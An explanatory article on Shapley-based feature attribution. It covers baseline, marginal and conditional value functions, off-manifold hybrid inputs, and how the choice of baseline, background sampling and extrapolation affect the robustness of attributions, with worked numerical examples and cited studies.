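# Baselines and off-manifold inputs in Shapley-based feature attribution

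## What is a Shapley attribution, and what is an off-manifold input?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, positive or negative, that represents its share of the output. If a model predicts a person's salary from age, education and occupation, the attribution for age is the part of the prediction that comes from this person's age, relative to a reference such as the average predicted salary. A Shapley attribution computes these shares with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The input whose prediction is being explained is called the explicand.

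The formula requires the model's output when only some of the features are known. Most models accept only complete inputs, so whoever computes the attribution has to fill in the unknown features, either from one reference input (a baseline) or from a distribution of baselines (a reference distribution). This often produces off-manifold inputs, which are combinations of feature values that occur rarely or never in real data, such as a ten-year-old pensioner. The attributions can depend on the model's output for these inputs, even though its training data contained few or none of them.

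### The Shapley value

A coalitional game has a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. Each subset is called a coalition, and v(S) is what its members earn together without the others. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, imagine a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. The problem is how to divide the profit of the full staff among the employees. Paying each employee the profit lost when only that person is absent would give nothing to two people who can do the same job, since either can cover for the other.

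The Shapley value looks instead at every group that an employee might join. Player i receives

φ_i(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, meaning the amount by which the payoff rises when i joins. The first bracket is a weight. To see where it comes from, let the players enter a room one at a time in random order. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i. The weight is thus the probability that i finds exactly S in the room, and φ_i is the average marginal contribution of i over all orders. With two players the formula shrinks to

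φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

and φ_2 follows by exchanging the labels.

Lloyd Shapley published this solution in 1953. His article, which Cambridge University Press later put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), starts from three axioms and deduces the value from them. Modern texts usually state four, as do Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*:

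- Efficiency: the shares of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in those games.

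The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Any game is a weighted sum of elementary games, one for each non-empty coalition T, plus the constant v(∅), which gives nobody a share. In the elementary game for T, a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and receive zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each receives 1/|T|. Linearity then fixes each player's share in the original game as the weighted sum of their shares in the elementary games.

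An exact calculation requires v for all 2^n coalitions, which is 1,024 values for ten players and more than a billion for thirty. Software therefore usually samples coalitions or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

### From a model to a game

A Shapley attribution treats a model's features as the players in a game and the model's output as the payoff. A game assigns a payoff to any set of players, but a model f takes a full list of feature values and has no defined output when some are missing. Chen and colleagues say in a section heading that machine learning models are not coalitional games. Someone therefore has to define the game by choosing a value function v(S), which gives the payoff when only the features in S are known.

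Researchers agree that features in the coalition keep their values from the explicand x, but disagree about what it means for the other features to be absent. One approach is to train a new model on each subset of features and compare the predictions. This requires up to 2^n models, and the resulting attribution describes all of them, not only the model in use. The more common approach is to keep the one trained model and fill in values for the absent features.

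Three value functions recur in the literature. In the formulas below, x_S stands for the explicand's values for the features in the coalition, "rest" marks the features outside the coalition, X is a random input from the data distribution, and E is the expected value, or average.

The simplest takes every absent value from one fixed baseline x':

v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest)

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Shapley values computed using a baseline Baseline Shapley, or BShap, and also popularised the word "explicand". A baseline might be a vector of zeros, the average of the data, or an actual record, and the choice can change the attributions a good deal.

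Marginal Shapley replaces the single baseline with an average:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here the absent features are drawn from their joint distribution in the data, regardless of the values in the coalition. This preserves dependences among the absent features but breaks those between absent and known features. By linearity, the result equals the average of Baseline Shapley over baselines drawn from the data, so the method is also called "random baseline Shapley", or RBShap.

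Conditional Shapley averages only over inputs that match the explicand on the coalition:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sundararajan and Najmi call it conditional expectations Shapley, or CES. When features are continuous or numerous, the data seldom contain enough exact matches, so the conditional expectation has to be estimated.

The salary model shows how the marginal and conditional value functions differ. If the explicand is a 17-year-old and the coalition contains only age, the marginal value function combines the age of 17 with occupations from the whole working population, including surgeons and judges. The conditional one uses only the occupations that 17-year-olds have. If age and occupation were independent, the two would give the same answer. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential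 modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and trace much of the disagreement between methods to it.

Marginal Shapley also has a causal reading. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the computer. Typing a different age into the program doesn't change the other entries, so an experimenter who sets some entries by hand should draw the rest from their ordinary distribution. This is why some authors call marginal Shapley "interventional Shapley". Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use "interventional" more broadly, for any causal structure among the features, and treat the marginal version as a special case.

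Shapley's uniqueness theorem shows that there is one fair division for a given v, so it does not help to choose among these options. A different v is a different game with its own unique division, which is how Sundararajan and Najmi arrive at "many" Shapley values. The axioms also apply to the game, while a user of an attribution normally cares about the model. For example, the dummy axiom guarantees zero to a feature that never changes v. The corresponding property for models, called dummy or sensitivity, requires zero for a feature that never changes f. Baseline and Marginal Shapley have this property because a feature that f does not use cannot alter any term in their formulas. With conditional expectations it can fail, because a known feature also carries information about the absent ones.

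Efficiency carries over more easily, although the total being divided depends on the value function. Baseline Shapley divides f(x) − f(x'), the difference between the predictions for the explicand and the baseline. Marginal and Conditional Shapley divide f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the prediction for the explicand and the average prediction.

The choice of value function has been an open question since Shapley values were first used in machine learning. Statisticians had used them to divide the fit of a linear regression among its variables, retraining the regression on each subset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied them to single predictions of any classifier. Their 2009 method had also retrained the model for every subset, but the 2010 method kept one model, averaged its predictions over all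 possible values of the absent features with equal weight, and estimated the result by sampling. Their motivating example was the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so methods that vary one feature at a time give neither value any credit. With both hidden, the expected answer is ¾, since three of the four combinations yield 1. The Shapley value credits each feature with ⅛, which together account for the ¼ difference between the expected answer and the actual answer of 1.

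Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then brought six existing attribution methods under one definition and introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), whose software made the approach popular. They defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which turns it into the marginal expectation. The best-known Shapley method is therefore defined with one value function but often computed with another. Janzing and colleagues regard the approximation as conceptually better than the definition. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, favor the conditional expectation, largely because of the inputs on which the marginal version evaluates the model.

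### Hybrid inputs and the data manifold

A hybrid input takes the coalition's features from the explicand and the remaining features from a baseline. Frye and colleagues call such inputs "splices". If the explicand and the baseline differ in all n features, a Baseline Shapley calculation uses the explicand, the baseline and 2^n − 2 hybrids. With ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 inputs are hybrids. Marginal Shapley repeats this calculation for many baselines.

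A hybrid input can be absurd even when the explicand and the baseline are both ordinary. Suppose the explicand is a retired person of 70 and the baseline is a schoolchild of 10. The coalition that contains only employment status produces a retired child. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born as products of shuffling the columns of a dataset independently. They point out that SHAP calculations face the same problem. With images, a hybrid can be a picture with scattered pixels from another picture. If the baseline is black, the hybrid is a picture full of black specks, an example used by Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*.

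The data density p measures how common an input is. For features with a finite number of values, p(x) is the probability of the combination x. For continuous features, it is a probability density, which is higher where data points are more concentrated. An off-manifold input is one in a region where p is zero or very small. Not every hybrid is off-manifold. If height and favourite colour are independent, swapping one person's favourite colour for another's yields a plausible person. But hybrids can be off-manifold when features depend on each other, as they do in most datasets.

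In geometry, a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. Frye and colleagues use the word in a fairly strict sense. If d hidden variables generate n observed features, with d smaller than n and almost no noise, the data lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the n-dimensional space of possible inputs, and a hybrid generally falls off that surface. Most of the literature on Shapley values uses the word more loosely, for the region where the density is high, whether or not that region is a surface. Such a region has no natural edge, so someone has to decide how low the density must be for an input to count as off-manifold.

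### An example with two features

A very small example makes the calculation visible, and it will serve for comparing the other value functions as well. It adapts one by Janzing and colleagues, in which two binary features always have the same value. Here they nearly always do:

p(0,0) = p(1,1) = 0.49 and p(0,1) = p(1,0) = 0.01

Each feature by itself is 0 or 1 with probability one half. If the two were independent, each mismatched combination would have probability 0.25, so the dependence makes each one 25 times less likely. The only change from the original example is that these combinations are possible, whereas there they have probability zero.

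Model f returns the first feature, f(x1, x2) = x1, and model g returns the second, g(x1, x2) = x2. The features match 98% of the time, so a user could hardly tell the models apart on typical data, even though each uses a different feature.

The explicand is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0). Baseline Shapley evaluates each model on four inputs, one for each coalition:

| Features in the coalition | Input evaluated | Probability of the input | Output of f | Output of g |
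|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | (1,0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | (0,1) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| both | (1,1) | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows are the baseline and the explicand, both common inputs. The middle rows are hybrids, and both are rare. The two-player formula gives, for f,

φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

φ_2 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

and for g,

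φ_1 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

φ_2 = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

The attributions are therefore (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. Each pair sums to 1, the difference between the predictions for (1,1) and (0,0), as efficiency requires. Each model's unused feature receives zero, as the dummy property requires. The attributions accurately describe how the two formulas work.

It rests entirely on the hybrids, though. Let h be any model with h(0,0) = 0 and h(1,1) = 1, so that h agrees with f and g on both common inputs. Substituting into the formula gives

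φ_1 = ½ [1 + h(1,0) − h(0,1)]

φ_2 = ½ [1 + h(0,1) − h(1,0)]

The division of credit depends only on the difference between the model's outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), two inputs that together make up 2% of the data. A model that returns 1 only when both features are 1 outputs 0 at both of these inputs, so its attributions are (½, ½). This model agrees with f on 99% of the data, and the same is true for g.

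## How does the choice of baseline change the attributions?

The example with two binary features used the baseline (0,0). A different baseline changes both the total divided among the features and the hybrid inputs the model is run on, so a single prediction can have many different attributions.

### Linear models and products

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n. When feature i joins a coalition, its value switches from x'_i to x_i and all other entries stay as they were. The output therefore changes by w_i (x_i − x'_i), whichever features joined earlier. All the marginal contributions of the feature are the same number, and so is their average:

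φ_i = w_i (x_i − x'_i)

Suppose a credit-scoring model adds 0.2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. The attribution for this applicant's income is +2 points with a baseline income of $30,000, zero with a baseline of $40,000, and −4 points with a baseline of $60,000.

Under Baseline Shapley, a feature that has the same value in the explicand and the baseline gets an attribution of zero in any model, linear or not, because adding it to a coalition leaves the input unchanged. A zero can therefore mean that the model ignores the feature, or only that the feature has the same value in both inputs.

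In a linear model, the attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's own baseline value. This changes when features interact. For the product f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the two-player formula simplifies to

φ_1 = ½ (x1 − x'1)(x2 + x'2)

φ_2 = ½ (x2 − x'2)(x1 + x'1)

Each attribution is the feature's own change multiplied by the average of the other feature's two values. For the explicand (2,3), where the model outputs 6, three baselines give:

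| Baseline | Output at the baseline | φ_1 | φ_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2,0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The baselines (0,0) and (2,0) have the same output, so the attributions have the same total. With (2,0), however, the first feature already has its final value, so the second receives all the credit. When the baseline changes from (0,0) to (1,1), the second feature's distance from its baseline falls from 3 to 2, but its attribution remains 3 because the first feature's average value rises from 1 to 1.5.

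### Random baselines and background samples

An analyst who does not want to rely on one baseline can average the attributions over several, as Marginal Shapley does. For the product model, weighting the baselines (0,0) and (1,1) equally gives attributions of (2.5, 3), halfway between the first two rows of the table.

This calculation uses whole rows of the data as baselines. One can instead draw each absent feature independently from its own values in the data. Each feature is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the baselines (0,1) and (1,0) now occur too, each a quarter of the time. Their attributions are (4, 2) and (1.5, 4.5), and the average over all four baselines is (2.625, 3.125).

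The two results differ because of the coalition in which both features are absent. Whole rows then give an average output of 0.5, while independent draws give 0.25, since only one of the four combinations has a product of 1. When only one feature is absent, it makes no difference whether its value comes from a row or from a separate draw. The total to be divided is therefore 0.25 larger with independent draws, and each feature receives half of the increase. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same distribution and the explicand (1,1) to show that the methods are not equivalent. Independent draws also produce the baselines (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur in the original mix.

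Common SHAP software fills all the absent features of a hybrid from the same row of a background dataset, which the user supplies. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this calculation for Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, two estimators that work with any model. With (0,0) and (1,1) as the background rows, the target is therefore (2.5, 3).

The background is usually only a sample of the training data, because each extra row adds a model evaluation for every coalition. With 100 rows and ten features, a full calculation takes about 100,000 evaluations for one explicand. The result is exact for those 100 rows but would differ for another sample. In a linear model, the attribution of feature i is its weight w_i times the difference between x_i and the feature's background average. If the feature has standard deviation s_i in the data, the attribution's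 standard deviation across random samples of K rows is |w_i| s_i / √K. With 100 rows, that is a tenth of |w_i| s_i, and reducing it to a hundredth would take 10,000 rows.

Errors of this size can change how features rank. Suppose two independent features have weights and standard deviations of 1, and their attributions would be 0.50 and 0.45 if the background were the whole population. With random samples of 100 rows, the difference between the estimated attributions has a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly three times the true difference of 0.05. The smaller attribution ranks higher in roughly 36% of samples, and two analysts with separate samples disagree about the order almost half the time. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't reduce the error.

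### The axioms for Baseline Shapley

Shapley's theorem does not determine which game to choose, so Sundararajan and Najmi look for a stronger result, in which the axioms apply to the model f and therefore also help select the game. They start by restating the four standard axioms for f. Symmetry, for example, requires two features to get equal attributions if the model treats them interchangeably and they have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline.

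When features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy these four properties. One is Integrated Gradients, which moves from the baseline to the explicand in a straight line and adds up the model's rate of change with respect to each feature along the way. Baseline Shapley instead switches features one at a time from their baseline values to the explicand's values. For f = (x1 + x2)³, the explicand (5,1) and the baseline (0,0), Baseline Shapley gives (170, 46) and Integrated Gradients gives (180, 36). Both pairs add up to 216.

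With two more axioms, Baseline Shapley becomes the only method that satisfies them all. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same under a change of units or zero point, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, provided the analyst converts the explicand, baseline and model consistently. Demand monotonicity requires that if a model's output never falls when feature i rises, raising the explicand's value for i must not lower the attribution for i. Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness result, which replaces demand monotonicity with proportionality. This axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the explicand's values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In the example, Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36 to features with values 5 and 1.

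The proof reduces attribution to a problem economists had already solved, how to share a joint cost among people with different demands. It first uses affine scale invariance to shift the baseline to zero and flip the sign of any negative feature values. It then uses linearity to write the model as the difference between two nondecreasing functions, by adding and subtracting a steep enough linear function, which requires the model's derivatives to be bounded. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, for which an earlier theorem by Friedman and Moulin shows that only one method satisfies the axioms. That method corresponds to Baseline Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi leave efficiency out of their final list of axioms, but the cost-sharing theorem includes it and the result needs it, because doubling every attribution would preserve the other five properties.

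This is an argument for Baseline Shapley over other ways of using a baseline, if one accepts demand monotonicity. It does not help us choose the baseline, which the theorem takes as given. The attributions (3, 3), (2, 3) and (0, 6) in the table all come from Baseline Shapley, the method the axioms select.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know which of the features they can change counted against them. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero, and the other features account for the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes extra effort. Where no choice is compelling, they suggest averaging the attributions over random baselines. Averaging preserves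 the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity axioms, but it preserves symmetry between two features only if the distribution of baselines also treats them symmetrically.

### Proposals for choosing a baseline

A vector of zeros is the simplest choice. It makes sense when zero means absence, as in word counts for a document, because the attributions then describe the contributions of the words present. In other data, zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale. Suppose a linear model's output rises by one unit per degree Celsius and the explicand is 20 °C. With a baseline of 0 °C, temperature receives an attribution of 20. If the same data are in Fahrenheit, a baseline of zero corresponds to about −17.8 °C, and temperature receives 37.8. Baseline Shapley is invariant to a change of scale only if the baseline refers to the same physical state, and always using zero does not ensure this. In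 images, black pixels receive no attribution under a black baseline, even if they form the object that the model recognises.

When the baseline is the mean of the data, the attributions explain how the explicand differs from an average input. This removes the dependence on units, but the average may not be a possible input. A person cannot have 1.8 children, and the average of many photographs is a grey blur. The prediction for the average input also need not equal the average prediction. For a model with one feature, f(x) = x², and the explicand 2, baselines of 0 and 4 give attributions of 4 and −12, which average −4. The mean of the two baselines is 2, which equals the explicand, so using it as the baseline gives an attribution of 0.

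A random sample of the data avoids this problem because every baseline is a real record, and the attributions explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction. Apart from sampling error, the main drawback is that averaging can hide opposite effects. If half of the sample earns $30,000 and half earns $50,000, the applicant on $40,000 may receive +2 points for income in one comparison and −2 in the other, which average to a reported attribution of zero. The hybrids can still be off-manifold, where the model's output may be unreliable, so some methods weight them by data density.

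For classifiers, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model scores the classes equally. The attributions then explain what moved the prediction from this neutral point to the predicted class. Morasso and colleagues want the sign of an attribution to have a clear meaning, so that if a model distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, for example, a doctor can tell whether a larger hippocampus pushed the prediction towards "healthy". They also object to baselines far from the data, because the attributions may reflect little more than the distance to the baseline and be similar for both classes. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks one for each input being explained.

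Neutrality alone does not determine a baseline, which is why that last step is needed. Suppose a classifier applies a threshold of 2 to the product model, so that (1,2) and (2,1) are both on the boundary. For the explicand (2,3), the baseline (1,2) gives attributions of (2.5, 1.5), whereas (2,1) gives (0, 4). The attributions therefore depend on the rule for picking a boundary point, and the chosen point need not resemble real data. The method also does not carry over directly to regression models, which have no decision boundary. Morasso and colleagues developed it for Integrated Gradients and tested it on synthetic data, so its value for Shapley attributions is an open question.

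Neutrality can also apply to single features. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that a feature's replacement value x'_i should carry no information about the label y, so that p(y | x'_i) = p(y). The attribution then compares the feature's actual value with an uninformative one.

Lu's example is the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT classifies as negative. Measuring the contribution of "plot" involves comparing versions of the review with and without it while other words vary. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, which rises to 0.51 when "practice" replaces "plot". The word "plot" appears to make the review much less negative, although the difference may come from an unusual effect of "practice". But in Lu's reference ranking, "plot" is the second-strongest contributor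 to the negative prediction, after "confusing". That ranking comes from testing candidate rankings suggested by language-processing researchers, so it is not an independent ground truth. Since p(y) can be hard to estimate, Lu's practical method gives more weight to replacements that leave the model uncertain between the labels.

Lu notes that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a replacement to be uninformative in combination with other features. The logical function "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, is an example. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing one feature's value doesn't help predict the output, so every baseline meets Lu's condition. Yet for the explicand (1,0), the baseline (0,0) gives all the credit to the first feature, while (1,1) gives it all to the second.

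Another approach is to compare the explicand with similar cases. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, do this for unusual electricity readings. Their background is the 100 training examples most similar to the anomaly. When measuring similarity, they give more weight to features that matter more in a separate random-forest model. The attributions then describe how the anomaly differs from comparable periods, such as other cold winter evenings. Across ten models and five datasets, this approach reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average.

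Part of that gain comes from the design, because a fixed rule for selecting rows removes most of the randomness in the background, and similar rows vary less than random ones. Lower variability therefore doesn't show that the local comparison is more useful. A feature receives little credit when the anomaly and its neighbours have similar values for it, so if all of them occurred on cold evenings, the attribution for temperature will be small even if cold weather explains most of the consumption. Each explicand also has its own background, which makes it harder to compare attributions between anomalies.

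### How large are the effects in practice?

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP results change when only the background sample changes. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. For each test case they calculated SHAP values five times, each with a new background of 100 training rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They set the threshold for substantial disagreement about the three most important features by randomly perturbing a common ranking and measuring the average disagreement.

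With Kernel SHAP and randomly chosen rows, disagreement was highest for a neural network called FT-Transformer. It exceeded the threshold in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three of the datasets and in 49% on the fourth, a set of 45,000 credit records called Give Me Some Credit. On the credit data, the top-ranked feature differed between the two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The top rank was much more stable on the two smallest datasets, where the same feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

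The calculation covered all 1,024 coalitions of the credit data's ten features, so the background rows are the most likely source of these differences. The attributions themselves moved little, and almost no pair of runs had attributions whose ordinary (Euclidean) distance exceeded the corresponding threshold. This pattern is expected if several features have similar attributions, as in the example with 0.50 and 0.45. Someone who reads only the ranking, such as an applicant looking for the main reason for a refusal, would notice a change that doesn't show up in the distance. More background rows should help. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

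A common shortcut is to summarise the training data with k-means clustering, which replaces the rows with a small number of typical points. This made repeated runs agree much more closely with each other, but moved the attributions away from those calculated with the full training set. On the credit data, the average difference from the full-data attributions was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. For the decision tree, the three leading features differed substantially from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows. The typical points need not be real records, and they define a new reference distribution with its own Shapley values. Sampling more rows therefore brings the attributions closer to the full-data result, but repeating the k-means calculation does not.

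Deliberate changes of baseline can have effects that are easier to interpret. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues with a neural network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero everywhere, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and most of the credit went to the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With a projected map for 2025, they explained a difference of only 0.3 °C and were small everywhere. Each of the three attribution maps is correct for its baseline, but a reader who did not know the baseline could easily mistake one for another.

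Higgs and colleagues also ran their own comparison of seven explanation methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic set of three equations from 1963 that describes a simplified form of convection. They trained a neural network to forecast the system a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. Because the equations are known, they could calculate reference attributions directly from the physics and compare them with each method's results at 500 states. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients used the system's mean state as their baseline. Other methods implicitly measured contributions from zero, a state the system never visits.

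The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical reference built for the same family of methods, excluding one variant that behaved differently. They correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference built for the other family. This drop does not measure baseline dependence alone, because the two families also differ in their formulas and the comparison kept the baseline for Shapley values fixed. The results still show that a method can match one well-defined reference closely and another poorly, even when both come from the exact equations.

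One way to try to settle the choice is to measure which baseline gives the more faithful attributions. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure for models of physical processes, where the features are regions of space. Its method trains a neural network to predict Shapley attributions quickly. The paper mostly uses a zero baseline, because it is easy to interpret and makes different inputs comparable, but notes that this baseline can produce physically implausible inputs. For two datasets of air and fluid flow, it uses average values instead.

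The faithfulness score measures how well the summed attributions of the features in a coalition S predict v(S) − v(∅), across 10,000 random coalitions. A perfect match scores 1. With 64 regions, the median score was 0.952 for a simulated one-dimensional flow with a zero baseline and 0.910 for flow around a cylinder with an average baseline. These scores cannot rank the baselines, partly because the data differ, but also because the value function v already depends on the baseline. The score only measures how well the attributions summarise the game that the baseline defines. In a linear model, the sum is exact for every coalition and every baseline, so the income attributions of +2, −4 and 0 in the credit-scoring example would all come from explanations with a perfect score.

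## What goes wrong when a model is evaluated off its data, and what would robustness mean?

Whichever baseline an analyst chooses, a Shapley calculation may run the model on hybrid inputs unlike any real data. The model returns a number for each one, but its training and testing give little reason to trust those outputs.

### Extrapolation

Training reduces a model's error on the training data, and testing measures its error on new data from the same source. Both weight inputs by how often they occur. If a region contains a share q of the data, and all labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, changing the model's outputs in that region can change the expected squared error by at most q. If q is 0.0001, a test set of 1,000 rows has about a 90% chance of containing no input from the region, and the model's outputs there then have no effect on the test score.

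A model extrapolates when it makes predictions for inputs unlike its training data. Its outputs then depend mainly on the type of model and on chance details of training, such as the random initial weights of a neural network.

The models f(x1, x2) = x1 and g(x1, x2) = x2 receive different attributions even if they disagree on only 2% of inputs, where the two features differ. If the label always equals the first feature, f makes no errors and g is wrong only on that 2%, so g has a 36% chance of a perfect score on a test set of 50 rows. For the explicand (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), the Baseline Shapley attributions are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. These would stay the same if the features differed a thousand times less often, because the Baseline Shapley formula does not contain the data density.

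*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies extrapolation in permutation importance, a related method that shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Each shuffled row is a hybrid input, with one value from another row and its own values for the other features.

In one simulation, the label equaled the first of two features plus a little noise, and the second feature had no effect. The features had a 0.9 correlation, so the 200 training points lay close to the diagonal of a square and left two corners almost empty. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned the right pattern near the diagonal. In those corners, its predictions also varied with the second feature.

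A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average label of the training points in each. A rectangle that covers an empty corner has to extend horizontally or vertically until it reaches data. In the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, one tree may use points where both features are high and get roughly the right answer, while another may use points where both are low and get a wrong one. Shuffling x2 moves many points into these corners, so x2 appears to matter even though it has no effect. Neural networks had a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on such data, predictions varied much more between networks away from the data than near it.

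A larger simulation had ten features with known effects, and five of the features had equal effects. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When two of the five equal features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. More data removed the distortion at weak correlations but only reduced it at strong ones.

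Linear regression still gave the correct ranking, as did the true function when Hooker and Mentch analysed its permutation importance mathematically. The distortion therefore comes from what flexible models learn rather than from the shuffled rows themselves. Extrapolation is one cause, but a forest also tends to split more often on correlated features that share a strong signal.

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so what it learns near the data also applies where there is no data, provided the true relationship is linear. Adding interaction terms can remove this protection. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston Housing data, which contain house values and 13 features. On test data it explained about 92% of the variance, more than a neural network (85%) or a random forest (80%). For one house, whose value was 8.8 and predicted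 value was 6.0, the SHAP value for the property tax rate was 448. The calculation for this house included a prediction of −1,000. Because attributions must add up to an ordinary total, large negative values have to offset the large positive ones, and some attributions for highway access were around −400.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect for the neural network and the random forest. For the forest, this is partly because it averages labels from the training data, so its predictions can never leave the range of those labels. But plausible attributions are not evidence that the outputs on hybrids are right. The forest in the two-feature simulation also stayed within the range of its labels, and it still gave importance to a feature that had no effect.

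The gap between a model's behaviour on and off the data also affects audits. Taufiq and colleagues recount that researchers have used this gap to make biased models look unbiased.

### Small changes to the model or the input

An attribution is robust if small changes to the model or the explicand cannot change it much. A precise definition must specify which changes count as small. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, measure a change to the model by the largest gap between the old and new outputs. They derive bounds for filling in absent features from a baseline, the marginal distribution or the conditional distribution.

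Suppose the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ at any input. In Baseline and Marginal Shapley, each v(S) is an output or an average of outputs, so it also differs by at most δ between the models. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v, so it can differ by up to 2δ, and so can an attribution, which averages marginal contributions. With n features, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions is at most 2√n·δ, which is about 0.063 for ten features and δ = 0.01.

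The same bound holds for Conditional Shapley, but δ only has to cover inputs that can occur in the data, because the conditional averages use only those inputs. If two models agree on all such inputs, Conditional Shapley gives them the same attributions. Lin and colleagues call this strong implementation invariance. Baseline and Marginal Shapley have only the weak version, which guarantees equal attributions for models that agree on every input, including inputs that cannot occur in the data.

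The difference matters when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Engineers usually check the compressed model on test data, which cannot show that it is close to the original everywhere. The attributions from Baseline or Marginal Shapley may therefore change even if the predictions on real inputs barely do.

A more general bound covers models that are close only in some region R. If they differ by at most δ in R, and their outputs always lie between −B and B, then v(S) differs by at most

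δ·Q + 2B·(1 − Q)

where Q is the probability that an input with filled-in features falls in R. The second term allows for the largest possible disagreement whenever the input falls outside.

The models f and g agree on the region {(0,0), (1,1)}, so δ is 0 there. Their outputs are 0 or 1, so they differ by at most 1, which can replace 2B. Suppose the explicand is (1,1) and only the first feature is known. With the baseline (0,0), the filled-in input is (1,0), so Q is 0 and the bound is 1. Under the marginal distribution, the second feature is 1 with probability 0.5, so Q and the bound are both 0.5. Under the conditional distribution, that probability is 0.98, so the bound is 0.02. The actual differences equal these bounds, since v({1}) is 1 for f in all three cases and 0, 0.5 and 0.98 for g.

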